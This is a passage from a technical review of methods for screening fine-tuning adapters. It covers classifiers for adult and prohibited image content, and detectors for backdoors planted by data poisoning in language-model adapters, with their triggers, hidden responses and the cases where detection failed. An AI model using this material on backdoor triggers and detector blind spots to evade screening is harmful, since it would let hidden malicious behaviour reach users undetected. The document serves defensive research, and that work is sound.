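Paul's classifier was trained on healthy and DPO adapters and had an AUROC of 0.00 on the ten unfamiliar, steered adapters. Paul explains that every steered adapter had a lower drift score than every DPO adapter.

Llama Guard also misclassified these adapters' meaningless output as harmful, which makes the result hard to interpret. Including six of them in the main comparison would have raised ρ from 0.72 to 0.84, and Paul rightly left them out. The ranking may have reversed because the adapters were broken, in which case a working adapter from another method might score differently.

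The comparison with DPO adapters also doesn't show whether the steered adapters scored above the healthy ones, which is what a host needs to know. The features can distinguish the two groups, since a classifier trained on examples of both separated them perfectly.

Paul suggests using a separate detector for each known training method, with an anomaly detector as a fallback for unknown ones. The fallback might work on the steered adapters. Each of their updates had essentially one direction, unlike trained updates, so a score based on shape would probably have rated them as unusual. Paul did not test this, and flagging adapters that produce only nonsense would not prevent much harm.

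### Adult content, image collections and the norm shortcut

Suriyakumar and colleagues were more careful to separate content from training method. For their controlled experiment, they trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult content. They chose the rank, learning rate, training length and other settings at random, so neither class had its own typical configuration. They repeated the analysis for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.

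One supervised detector used Gaussian probing, which averages a model's activations as it processes random noise. A second used the adapter's raw weights, compressed to 256 numbers per layer by random projection. Both detectors were almost perfect when the adapters were split randomly into training and test sets.

A harder test left one whole image collection per class out of training and used the adapters for those collections as the test set. Both detectors still did well. The detector using raw weights did better for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and the one using Gaussian probing did better for SDXL.

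This seems to favour raw weights for two of the three generators, but Suriyakumar and colleagues suspected that the raw-weight detectors were picking up peculiarities of the image collections, so they trained classifiers to tell pairs of collections apart. A detector that responds only to adult content should separate an adult collection from an ordinary one but perform close to chance on two ordinary collections or two adult ones. Gaussian probing came close to this pattern for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. For SDXL, it seemed to respond to both content and collection. Classifiers using raw weights could tell collections apart even when both belonged to the same class.

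The pairwise test shows that raw weights contain information about the collection, but it doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that this information explains the better results on new collections. A detector could not have recognised those collections individually, because they were absent from training. It could have relied on a feature shared by several collections of one class, such as a visual style, but the test doesn't establish this.

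After testing their own adapters, the researchers collected real SDXL adapters from CivitAI, 493 ordinary ones and 525 for adult content. They labeled them using descriptions, sample images and user reports, so some labels are probably wrong. At first the two detectors seemed equally good, with AUROCs of 0.920 for raw weights and 0.924 for Gaussian probing.

But the two classes were typically trained with different settings. The median rank was 64 for adult-content adapters and 32 for ordinary ones, and the median learning rate was twice as high for adult content. Higher ranks and learning rates tend to produce larger updates. A classifier that used only the Frobenius norm of each layer's update did about as well as the one that used raw weights, which suggested that the raw-weight detector was using update size as a shortcut.

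To test whether the detectors relied on the size of an adapter's update, Suriyakumar and colleagues left the trained detectors unchanged and rescaled the test adapters so that every layer's update had the same norm. The AUROC of the raw-weight detector fell from 0.920 to 0.832, and its false positive rate rose by 20%. Its results also became less stable, with the margin of error growing from 0.012 to 0.095. The AUROC of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. The contrast between the two detectors is clear, although the test doesn't perfectly isolate their use of size, because rescaling an update also changes how strongly it affects the model.

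The norm was informative on CivitAI because the people who made adult adapters used different settings from other creators. In the controlled experiment, where settings were random, the two classes had similar norms, so adult content did not by itself produce larger updates. An OOD score based on the norm might therefore have shown a real association with adult content on CivitAI, but only because of the settings.

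Some weight scores do not fail under rescaling. Africa and colleagues used the leading left singular vector, u₁, which captures direction but not size. When they equalised the norms of their adapters, the AUROC for age stayed at 0.992.

### Detecting the prohibited class

For child sexual abuse material, Suriyakumar and colleagues used existing adapters held by authorised organisations. They did not handle any of the material or train any adapters on it. The supervised classifier sorted adapters as ordinary, adult or prohibited. With Gaussian probing, it identified every prohibited adapter in cross-validation, which tests each adapter with a classifier trained on other adapters.

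| Image generator | Prohibited adapters | Identified | Miss rate that the result can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Up to 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | Up to 8% |
| FLUX | 74 | 74 | Up to 4% |

The last column, calculated from the sample sizes, shows how little a perfect result on a small sample guarantees. If the classifier missed 15% of such adapters, it would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18. The calculation assumes the adapters are a random sample of those in circulation, which they probably are not.

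Raw weights were much less reliable for this class, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87. The researchers attribute this to the large number of weights per adapter and the small number of examples. Gaussian probing classified under 1% of ordinary adapters as prohibited for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 4.21% for FLUX. It also classified about 2% to 4% of adult adapters as prohibited. Some of those may not be errors, because nobody has checked what material the uploaders used.

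The main weakness is that class and source were confounded. The ordinary and adult adapters came from CivitAI and the prohibited ones from the authorised organisations, so differences in typical software or settings could have helped to separate them. Gaussian probing had resisted such shortcuts in the tests on adult content, but Suriyakumar and colleagues do not report an equivalent test for the prohibited class. They withhold the origins of these adapters for good reasons, so readers can't judge whether several came from the same maker, which would make the remaining ones easier to recognise.

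Activations can also vary slightly with the hardware. The researchers argue that this affects all classes equally, but that would be false if the organisations had processed the prohibited adapters on different machines from the others. They describe the results as evidence that the classes are separable in these data and do not promise near-perfect detection in practice.

### Novelty and supervision on the same adapters

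The most direct evidence about OOD scoring comes from Africa and colleagues' collection of 957 harmless adapters in seven categories. They used u₁ to compute the novelty scores described earlier, which were tested on detecting a category left out of the reference population, and to train a supervised detector on labelled examples of all seven categories.

| Category | AUROC of the novelty score | AUROC of the supervised detector |
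|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.96 | 0.951 |
| Scenes | 0.92 | 0.963 |
| Faces of different ages | 0.49 | 0.998 |

The novelty score and the supervised detector did equally well on textures. On faces, the category most relevant to child safety, the novelty score did no better than chance, while the supervised detector was nearly perfect with the same features. So u₁ contained the information, but the rule that turned u₁ into a score failed to use it. Li and colleagues likewise found that image detectors often ignored information in their features.

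The result covers two simple novelty scores, and another rule might do better. But the task was easier than the one a host faces, because the reference population contained no faces, while a real one would include many portraits. A host would need to identify which portraits were of children, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a novelty score could do that.

A classifier trained on labelled adapters could also make this finer distinction. Africa and colleagues trained one on 300 adapters, each of which had learned from faces of children, youths or adults. All the faces came from one collection of synthetic images, so the classifier could not rely on differences between collections. Its AUROC, averaged over the three age groups, was 0.993. Separate detectors for SDXL and a version of FLUX averaged 0.987 and 0.978, respectively.

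The classifier did not simply recognise the training recipe. Attempts to predict an adapter's rank, learning rate or optimiser (the rule that updates the weights during training) from u₁ gave AUROCs of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43. But the settings varied only a little (three ranks, three learning rates and two closely related optimisers), so this does not show that u₁ would be unaffected by a change as large as the one from supervised fine-tuning to DPO.

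Africa and colleagues also compared u₁ with a version of Gaussian probing. For age, u₁ scored slightly higher (0.993 against 0.967), and its lead was larger for distinguishing groups of related species (0.987 against 0.860). Across all seven categories, Gaussian probing scored higher (0.986 against 0.976), and combining the two gave scores between 0.993 and 0.995. Weights and activations therefore seem to contain partly different information. If the probing included the text encoder, a combination could also detect adapters that change only the text encoder, which u₁ misses because they don't alter the layers it uses.

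### What a lawful stand-in can establish

Africa and colleagues propose proxy supervision to train a detector without prohibited material. A host trains harmless adapters that differ in a lawful attribute related to the harm, such as age, and uses them as labelled examples. A detector of subject categories had an AUROC of about 0.87 with only three adapters per category and about 0.97 with 80.

Such a detector must also avoid confidently assigning an age group to adapters unrelated to age. When the researchers applied it to 627 adapters for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover, its highest probability for any age group averaged 0.367, close to the 0.333 of an even three-way split. None of the 627 adapters scored above 0.7, the threshold for a confident classification, and neither did any of the 100 adapters for faces without age labels.

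For adapters trained on mixtures of adult and child faces, the detector's estimate that the subject was a child passed the halfway point when about 55% of the faces were children's. In a separate test, u₁ distinguished harmless adapters trained on data with 5% to 10% faces from those trained on data with none, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.88.

Hiding the subject behind a trigger made detection harder. Africa and colleagues trained 60 harmless adapters that showed a particular age group only when the prompt contained a trigger. The average AUROC for recognising the age group was 0.83, compared with 1.00 for matching adapters without a trigger. It was 0.96 for children but 0.68 for youths. The paper gives chance as 0.33, the expected accuracy when guessing among three groups. Chance for AUROC is 0.5, so the result for youths is closer to chance than the paper's figure implies.

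The detectors may also perform worse on new sources of images. Two of the collections included birds, so the researchers trained a bird detector on each and tested it on the other. The AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when the training data included both. They take this as evidence that u₁ records the subject, which is fair, since both results are well above chance. But the large drop suggests that u₁ also records something about the source. Every adapter in the age experiments learned from a single collection of synthetic faces, so the 0.993 may overstate how well the detector would recognise children in other people's adapters.

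The most important limit is that an age detector has learned nothing about sexual content, so it should also flag harmless adapters, such as one for illustrations of schoolchildren. Africa and colleagues say their results do not guarantee detection of adapters that combine children with sexual content. A host could run an age detector alongside an adult-content detector and flag adapters that score highly on both. However, u₁ keeps only the strongest direction in each layer, so if one subject dominated an update, the other might barely appear in u₁. The two subjects could also blend into a direction that neither detector had learned, as can happen when a user merges two adapters.

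## Whether scores reveal backdoored adapters

A host that doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't test for it directly, so it has a strong reason to examine the weights. Three studies from 2026 tested whether the weights reveal backdoors planted by adding poisoned examples to the training data. None tested an attacker who knows how the detector works and tries to evade it.

### Why a backdoor might concentrate an update

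In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, the first version of their study, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) argued that backdoors should be visible in the weights because they are simple. A backdoor links a trigger to a response, so a single component of the weight update could carry it by detecting the trigger and adding a direction that produces the response. If that component is strong, the leading singular value should stand out. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a similar expectation for a backdoor that trains a group of units within a layer to steer the model in one direction.

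But the argument depends on how strong the backdoor's component is compared with everything else the adapter has learned. Suppose ordinary training gives a rank-8 adapter four components of strength 1.

| Effect of the backdoor | Singular values | Concentration (σ₁ / Σσᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 |
| Adds a strong component | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.43 |
| Adds a weak component | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.3 | 0.23 |
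| Takes over an existing component | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 |

A backdoor makes an adapter's update more concentrated only if it adds a strong component. A harmless adapter can also have a concentrated update. For example, one that opens every answer with the same greeting has learned something at least as simple as a backdoor.

The evidence cited for the argument is indirect. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026), which examines why LoRA training on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor already in the base model. One reason was that the updates' largest singular values were far smaller than those of the base weights. This is weak evidence about the shape of a poisoned update, but the study does show a gap in adapter screening. If the backdoor is in the base model, subtracting the base weights removes it from ΔW.

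Experiments on models that answer questions about images provide a counterexample. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used six kinds of backdoor attack on the module that passes image information to the language model. The singular values of the poisoned and clean updates were nearly identical, so a score based on their size or concentration would not have detected the attacks. However, while most of the poisoned update's five leading input directions were within 30 degrees of those in a clean update, one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing that direction reduced the attacks' success rate to almost zero.

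The clean update in that comparison came from training on the same task. A few training steps on a small clean sample produced a good substitute, but a host would need to know the adapter's task and have suitable data to do this. A harmless adapter that had learned an extra skill might also contain an unfamiliar direction.

*ProjLens* (2026) likewise found no dominant singular value in poisoned updates to this kind of module. The backdoor was still concentrated in a few components. The leading component alone did not reproduce it at all, but the leading three together gave a success rate of 75.4%.

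Researchers also disagree about the effect of rank. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggested that a moderately low rank forces the backdoor into a narrow, visible direction. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that LoRA may instead spread a backdoor across the available rank, while full fine-tuning can find a single clean direction for it. The LoRA backdoors in that paper were also weaker, which could explain why their signal was less clear. Some training recipes may therefore concentrate a backdoor in a narrow direction, but each recipe needs its own test.

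### Perfect separation with one kind of hidden response

In the later version of their study, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the supervised detector described earlier, with its 20-number signature, on the Llama, Qwen and Gemma model families. In each family, after calibration on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, the detector ranked all 50 new poisoned adapters above all 50 new clean ones. The detector in the first version used five numbers, was tested only on Llama, and made three errors on 100 test adapters.

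These results show that the two groups of adapters differed, but not that the backdoor caused the difference. The clean adapters had learned from eight public datasets, including school mathematics, reading comprehension and programming. The researchers do not state which ordinary data they used for the poisoned adapters. If that data came from fewer datasets, or from a different mix, the detector could have learned to recognise the data instead of the backdoor. Testing on new adapters from the same two groups can't rule this out. All the adapters had the same rank, so rank can't explain the result.

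In a second experiment, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined which tokens matched the leading singular vector of one matrix in the Llama adapters. The last step of a language model compares its internal state with a stored vector for every token and gives high scores to tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction. The researchers compared the singular vector with the same stored vectors and looked for the hidden response, a word such as "HACKED", among the top 20 tokens. They recorded its average position, counting it as 21 if it was absent.

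| Share of training examples poisoned | Average position of the hidden response |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

With 1% poisoning, the hidden response was almost never visible, yet the detector made no errors on a collection that included such adapters. It might have used a subtler trace of the backdoor in other matrices or features, or a difference between the groups unrelated to the backdoor.

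The hidden behaviours varied little. Half the poisoned adapters in the first version were triggered by a rare token and half by a phrase or pattern, but the hidden response was of the "HACKED" type. The perfect result therefore doesn't show that the detector would find an adapter that inserts insecure code or mislabels dangerous messages. The sample was also small, and no errors on 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 6%.

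Support for the concentration hypothesis weakened as the study grew. In the first version, kurtosis and concentration together made up about 80% of the classifier's weight, which the researchers took as confirmation. In the later version, the best feature varied between model families, and they concluded that the signal was spread over several features and matrices.

The first version also gives an example of a poisoned adapter whose numbers can't all be right. It lists a leading singular value of 8.5 that makes up 92% of the total, so the singular values must add up to about 9.2. But it lists a Frobenius norm of 12.3, and a matrix's Frobenius norm can't exceed the sum of its singular values.

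The choice of layer mattered more than rank. On a combined measure of separability that runs from 0 to 1, rank-16 adapters scored 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. At layer 21, rank-8 adapters scored 0.61 and rank-32 adapters scored 0.75. The detector reads only layer 21, so it depends on the backdoor leaving a trace there.

### A weight score that failed on a larger model

Lelle matched the two groups more closely. Every adapter in the main experiment learned to recognise injection attacks from the same ordinary examples, with the same settings and number of training steps. The poisoned adapters differed only in that their training data also included poisoned examples.

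Lelle's best score measures how unevenly training changed the model's weight matrices. For each of the 196 adapted matrices in the language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Lelle computed the norm of the update, adjusted for the size of the matrix. The score is the standard deviation of these norms.

This spread separated all 4 clean adapters from all 30 poisoned ones, but only narrowly. The highest clean value was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned value was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴, a difference of 1%. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean value, so the score works like a one-sided OOD score. However, Lelle had used the labels to pick this score from 19 candidates. A threshold based on four clean adapters is also unreliable, because a fifth from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four and triggering a false alarm.

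Features that measured how much the leading singular values dominated did little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle calls the concentration hypothesis "decisively rejected", which is slightly too strong, because poisoned adapters did have lower entropy in their feed-forward matrices (AUROC 0.917), and low entropy is a form of concentration. But the clearest sign of poisoning in this experiment was a small, widespread increase in norms.

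The spread may reflect a change in the training data rather than the backdoor itself. Two adapters, one trained with 5 poisoned examples and the other with 10, had spreads of 1.101 and 1.113, although the trigger worked no better on them than on a clean adapter. Adapters trained with 15 or 20 poisoned examples averaged 1.079 and 1.085, and the trigger worked on many of them. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few adapters. If the spread does respond to changes in the training data, a harmless extra rule in the data might raise it too, but Lelle's experiment included no adapters of that kind.

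In a poisoned adapter tested by Lelle, the backdoor did not depend most on the matrices that had changed most. Lelle ran the adapter on attacks that contained the trigger and replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those from a clean adapter. Without replacement, the trigger worked 73% of the time. Replacing the outputs of one type of feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers reduced this to as little as 3%, even though that type had grown less than the other two. Replacing the outputs of one type of attention matrix never brought the rate below 47%. A detector that uses only attention matrices, like that of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, might therefore miss much of what makes such a backdoor work.

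Lelle then repeated the experiment on a larger Qwen model (7 billion weights) and a small Llama model. The table gives the AUROC of five features.

| Feature | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | Qwen 7B (4 clean, 19 poisoned) | Llama 1B (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of norms | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average norm | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average norm of feed-forward matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
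| Ratio of attention norms to feed-forward norms | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
| Entropy of feed-forward matrices | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

None of the 19 features exceeded 0.70 on the 7-billion-parameter model, although the backdoors worked well. With 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time, but the average spread of those adapters was the same as that of the clean ones.

The random seed explains most of the failure. In Lelle's experiments, the seed determines an adapter's starting weights, the order of its training examples and which examples are poisoned. Regardless of the number of poisoned examples, the spreads (in units of 10⁻⁵) were between 5.73 and 6.00 for seed 1, 6.14 and 6.38 for seed 2, and 6.23 and 6.42 for seed 42. Poisoning shifted the average on the larger model by only 0.26 times the standard deviation of the clean adapters, compared with about 4.2 times on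 the smaller model.

Even the AUROC of 0.645 may overstate how well spread separates poisoned from clean adapters. Seed 42 gave the highest spreads, and nine of the 19 poisoned adapters used it, compared with one of the four clean adapters. Some of the separation could therefore come from the seeds.

On Llama, the average norm separated the groups perfectly, but this is weak evidence. A random ranking of the six adapters would put all three poisoned ones on top 1 time in 20, and with 19 candidate features, at least one could easily do so by chance. The features that succeeded are closely related, so their agreement adds little evidence.

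Changing the rank caused a different problem. Lelle also trained three clean and three poisoned adapters at each of ranks 8 and 32 on the smaller Qwen model. The spread separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at both ranks, but the values were on different scales. The table lists them in units of 10⁻⁴, with the rank-16 threshold of 1.052 applied to all three ranks.

| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Clean adapters flagged | Poisoned adapters flagged |
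|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A host can usually read an adapter's rank from its files and set a separate threshold for each rank. It can't correct for the seed in the same way, because it doesn't know how a clean adapter with the same seed would have turned out.

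### Testing behaviour without knowing the trigger

Lelle's second detector runs the adapter on known attacks, each preceded by a short phrase, and records how often the adapter labels them benign. Suppose one of 20 phrases gets attacks labeled benign 60% of the time and the others never do. The average rate is 3%, and the gap between the best phrase and the average is 57 percentage points. A large gap suggests a backdoor that responds to one particular phrase, while a high average suggests one that responds to many.

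The detector doesn't need the exact trigger if the list contains something close to it. Lelle's main trigger cited an RFC, one of a series of numbered internet documents, and strongly poisoned adapters also responded to other RFC numbers. When the list omitted the trigger but kept other RFC citations, both measures still perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones among the 34 tested. When the list had no RFC citations, the gap caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the average caught 26, at thresholds that no clean adapter exceeded. On this model, the weight score caught every poisoned adapter that the gap missed.

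Unlike the weight score, the behavioural detector also worked on the other models. The gap threshold of 0.025 from the small Qwen model correctly classified seven adapters for the larger Qwen model and four for Llama. The threshold probably transferred because rates of mislabelled attacks are roughly comparable across models, whereas the size of an update depends on the model, the rank and the seed. But each of these two groups contained only one clean adapter, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms.

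The Llama result was also partly luck. The adapters had learned to respond to the first word of the trigger, "per", instead of the RFC citation, and many phrases on the list happened to begin with "per". One of them, the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked at least 85% of the time on two of the three poisoned adapters.

A second trigger, made mostly of common words, was harder to detect. Adapters trained on it responded only to close variants. When Lelle left those variants off the list, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean adapter had 0.029. A host using the original threshold of 0.025 would have flagged the clean adapter. The average rate did slightly better, clearly identifying two of the three poisoned adapters.

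STRIP, another published test, adds random harmless text to an input that contains the trigger and measures how uncertain the model becomes. It relies on a backdoored model staying confident because the trigger fixes the answer. In Lelle's small trial with three clean and three poisoned adapters, the clean adapters recognised the attacks confidently and the poisoned ones were less certain. STRIP therefore had an AUROC of 0, a reversed ranking like those in earlier sections.

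The behavioural detector also needs more information than a weight score does. A host has to know the adapter's task, have test examples for it and decide which output would be harmful. This is simple for an adapter that labels attacks, but much harder for a general writing assistant.

### Comparing an update with its stated purpose

A company might ask a supplier to fine-tune a coding model so that it sends requests to the company's new internet address. An attacker might make a very similar change to steal data. The weights could look equally unusual in both cases, so a score based on the weights alone can't distinguish the requested change from the attack.

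In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model, GPT-6 Astra, a one-page summary of the weight changes and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. GPT-6 Astra then judged whether the fine-tuned model did anything relevant to security that the brief did not cover.

Most of the experiments used copies of Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, fully fine-tuned to write code that makes web requests. When the prompt contained the trigger, a backdoored model wrote code that sent the request to a different address. For example, a task might name billing.northwind.test, and the code would contact billing.northwind.invalid instead. Bulut included a model in the results only after checking that it had learned the behaviour.

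A script produced the summary without running any text through the models. One of its two tables covers tokens in the answers to six example tasks. For each token, the script calculates how changes to the model's last feed-forward block alter the scores of every token the model could write, then compares the result with 22 clean fine-tunes. In one backdoored model, the table showed that the update raised the score of "invalid" at the token "test", which none of the clean fine-tunes did. The other table lists tokens along the strongest directions of change throughout the model.

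From this page, the reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2%. The model flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the changed address, but flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were deleted instead. The verdict therefore depended on evidence of the backdoor, not just on the page looking odd.

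The brief had a large effect on what the reviewing model flagged. Under the standard brief, the fine-tuning was supposed to improve code for web requests without changing where requests go. The reviewing model flagged only 1 of the 47 when the brief instead allowed the exact change that the backdoor made, and 42 when it allowed a switch to a different address. It also flagged none of 16 models with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable when the trigger appeared. An OOD score cannot make these distinctions.

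One of Bulut's simpler baselines is close to an OOD score. It takes the most unusual row of the first table and measures how many standard deviations the row's top token scores above the average for the clean fine-tunes. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.838, but it flagged none of the 47 backdoored models at the threshold Bulut had set in advance. With a threshold chosen to give no more false alarms than the reviewing model, it flagged 15. Clean fine-tunes also produced very unusual rows, usually involving punctuation or ordinary code. The backdoor was identifiable by which token the update raised and where.

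In a small experiment on a larger Gemma model with 1 billion weights, the same baseline and threshold gave the right result in all 81 reviews. As in Lelle's study, the usefulness of a weight score depended heavily on the base model, although here the score worked better on the larger model.

Reading the page did not require a language model. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, though it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Bulut found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between the script and the language model. Most of the benefit came from presenting the weight changes as readable tokens.

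The method worked much less well on changes that Bulut had not designed the page for. The reviewing model flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another new destination, but only 6 of 15 that added a request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It also flagged only 2 of 16 models with two other kinds of harmful change, which another language model had proposed.

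Bulut also gave the reviewing model a different page, based on the responses of the base and fine-tuned models. Each model processed the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. This took 12 passes through the models and did not use the trigger.

| Page | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged | Clean LoRA adapters flagged |
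|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Output comparison | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The weight page revealed no backdoored adapters, partly because of how Bulut built it. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the table based on the last feed-forward block was empty. The other table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48, but the reviewing model flagged none of those. A page designed for adapters might do better. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes a similar limitation in its weight analysis, which covers only matrices that write to the model's running state.

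The output comparison shows that a backdoor can affect a model's responses even when the trigger is absent. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "invalid" from 0.0001 to 0.002 on an ordinary prompt. The model would still almost always write the correct address, so a test of its answers would show no problem, but a comparison of probabilities would show that the token had become 20 times as likely. A response score on ordinary prompts can therefore detect some backdoors that do not change the model's accuracy.

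These prompts, however, were web requests, the kind of task in which the hidden rule took effect. A host that tested the same adapters on cake recipes would have been much less likely to notice the changed address.

Public hosts would also struggle to supply the brief. Bulut assumes the brief is correct, which is reasonable for a company that commissioned the fine-tuning. A host usually has only the uploader's description, and the uploader could describe the suspicious change as intended. The standard brief also directed attention to the destination of requests, which the main backdoor changed. A description such as "improves coding" would give the reviewing model much less to compare with the evidence.

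## Thresholds, false alarms and changing adapter populations

A detector that ranks adapters well in an experiment can still produce mostly false alarms on a public site. The share of alarms that are false depends on the host's threshold and on how rare harmful adapters are.

### Choosing a threshold

A host that has only normal adapters can base the threshold on their scores. It holds out some adapters when building the score, then picks a threshold that few of them exceed. If it holds out 99 and uses their highest score, a new adapter from the same source has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher. Lowering that chance to 1 in 1,000 requires 999 held-out adapters. This limits false alarms, but it does not show how many harmful adapters the threshold will catch.

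A small or unrepresentative sample makes such a threshold unreliable. Bulut set each script's threshold at the lowest value that flagged no clean model in a development set. The script that looked for new words in web addresses then flagged 8.1% of new clean models. A threshold can also be too high. Lelle first set the behavioural detector's gap threshold by hand at 0.10, which would have caught only about 80% of the poisoned adapters. The calibrated threshold of 0.025 caught them all.

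With labelled examples of both classes, the host can place the threshold in the gap between their scores, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did. They set their thresholds a quarter of the way up the gap, at 0.417 for Qwen, 0.389 for Llama and 0.377 for Gemma, so the detector flags adapters at lower scores than it would with a threshold at the midpoint. Each threshold depends on only two of the roughly 100 adapters used to set it, so a single mislabelled file could move it a long way.

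If the classes overlap, there is no gap, and they instead choose the threshold with the highest value of Youden's J:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

For the eight adapters in the first section, J is 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47 at a threshold of 6 and 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60 at a threshold of 3.5, so 3.5 is the better threshold by this measure.

J gives equal weight to missing 1% of harmful adapters and flagging 1% of harmless ones, however common harm is. If 1 adapter in 1,000 is harmful, maximising J therefore treats one missed harmful adapter as being as bad as 999 false alarms. A host might accept that trade-off for adapters that generate child sexual abuse material, but probably not for an adapter that outputs "HACKED".

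In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) used J to detect language models altered so that they no longer tend to refuse harmful requests. The detector adds a weight score to a response score. The chosen threshold caught 93% of 57 such models and wrongly flagged 14% of 37 ordinary modified ones. When Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and tested it on another, the figures were 90% and 11%. The 11% is only four wrongly flagged models, and its 95% confidence interval is 3% to 22%.

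### Most flags are wrong when harm is rare

The reviewing model in Bulut's main experiment flagged 85% of backdoored models and 2.2% of clean ones. In that test, 40 of the 47 flags were correct. But about one model in eight was backdoored, which is probably far more than on a public site. If p is the share of adapters that are harmful, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

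pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The table applies Bulut's rates to 100,000 uploads.

| Share of uploads that are harmful | Harmful uploads flagged | Harmless uploads flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,500 | 1,980 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 850 | 2,178 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 2,198 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 or 9 | 2,200 | 0.4% |

If 1 in 1,000 uploads is harmful, catching every harmful upload would raise the share of correct flags only from 3.7% to 4.4%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 7.2%. The true false positive rate could be higher than 2.2%. Bulut gives an upper limit of 4.07% at 95% confidence, which would reduce the share of correct flags to about 2%. These figures overstate how well the method screens adapters, because they come from full fine-tunes, and the same method found none of the backdoored LoRA adapters.

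Nobody knows the true share of harmful adapters. Africa and colleagues searched the detailed training records of 13,224 image adapters for signs of a common way to hide a backdoor, which combines a rare trigger word with extra images that preserve the model's normal behaviour. Only 22 adapters, about 1 in 600, had both. This figure can't be used to estimate harm, because the combination has innocent uses and an attacker can delete the record. Rare trigger words alone appeared in 12.4% of the adapters, so a detector that relied on them would flag about 1,600.

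### What a test with no false alarms can prove

The detectors of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues flagged none of 50 harmless test adapters in each model family. If the true false positive rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)⁵⁰. At a rate of 1%, a test would produce no false alarms 61% of the time. The highest rate that the result can't exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

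f = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

For larger samples, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of harmless adapters tested.

Africa and colleagues' collection contains 63,288 adapters. If all were harmless, a false positive rate of 5.8% would produce about 3,700 flags, and a rate of 1% would produce about 630. A perfect result on 50 adapters is compatible with either number, or with none. (The detectors were built for language models and the collection is of image adapters, so this only illustrates the scale.)

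A convincing test would have to be much larger. Suppose that 1 adapter in 1,000 is harmful and the detector catches 85% of them. For half of the flagged adapters to be harmful, the false positive rate can't exceed about 1 in 1,200. Showing this at 95% confidence would require testing about 3,500 harmless adapters without a false alarm.

The limit also applies only to adapters like those tested. The harmless test adapters all had rank 16 and were trained on just four public datasets.

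### What is normal on a real site

Africa and colleagues collected their adapters from one large hosting site, which they do not name. Each percentage in the table is out of the adapters for which they could determine that property.

| Property | Share of adapters |
|---|---|
| Base model | FLUX 68.7%, SDXL 18.5%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 4.0%, others 8.7% |
| Rank | 47.4% have rank 16, 17.5% rank 4, 14.8% rank 32, 5.2% rank 64, 4.8% rank 2 or less, 3.3% rank 8, 1.7% rank 128 and 5.3% some other rank |
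| Adapted matrices | Attention and feed-forward or projection 64.2%, feed-forward or projection only 20.5%, attention only 13.1%, some convolution 2.2% |

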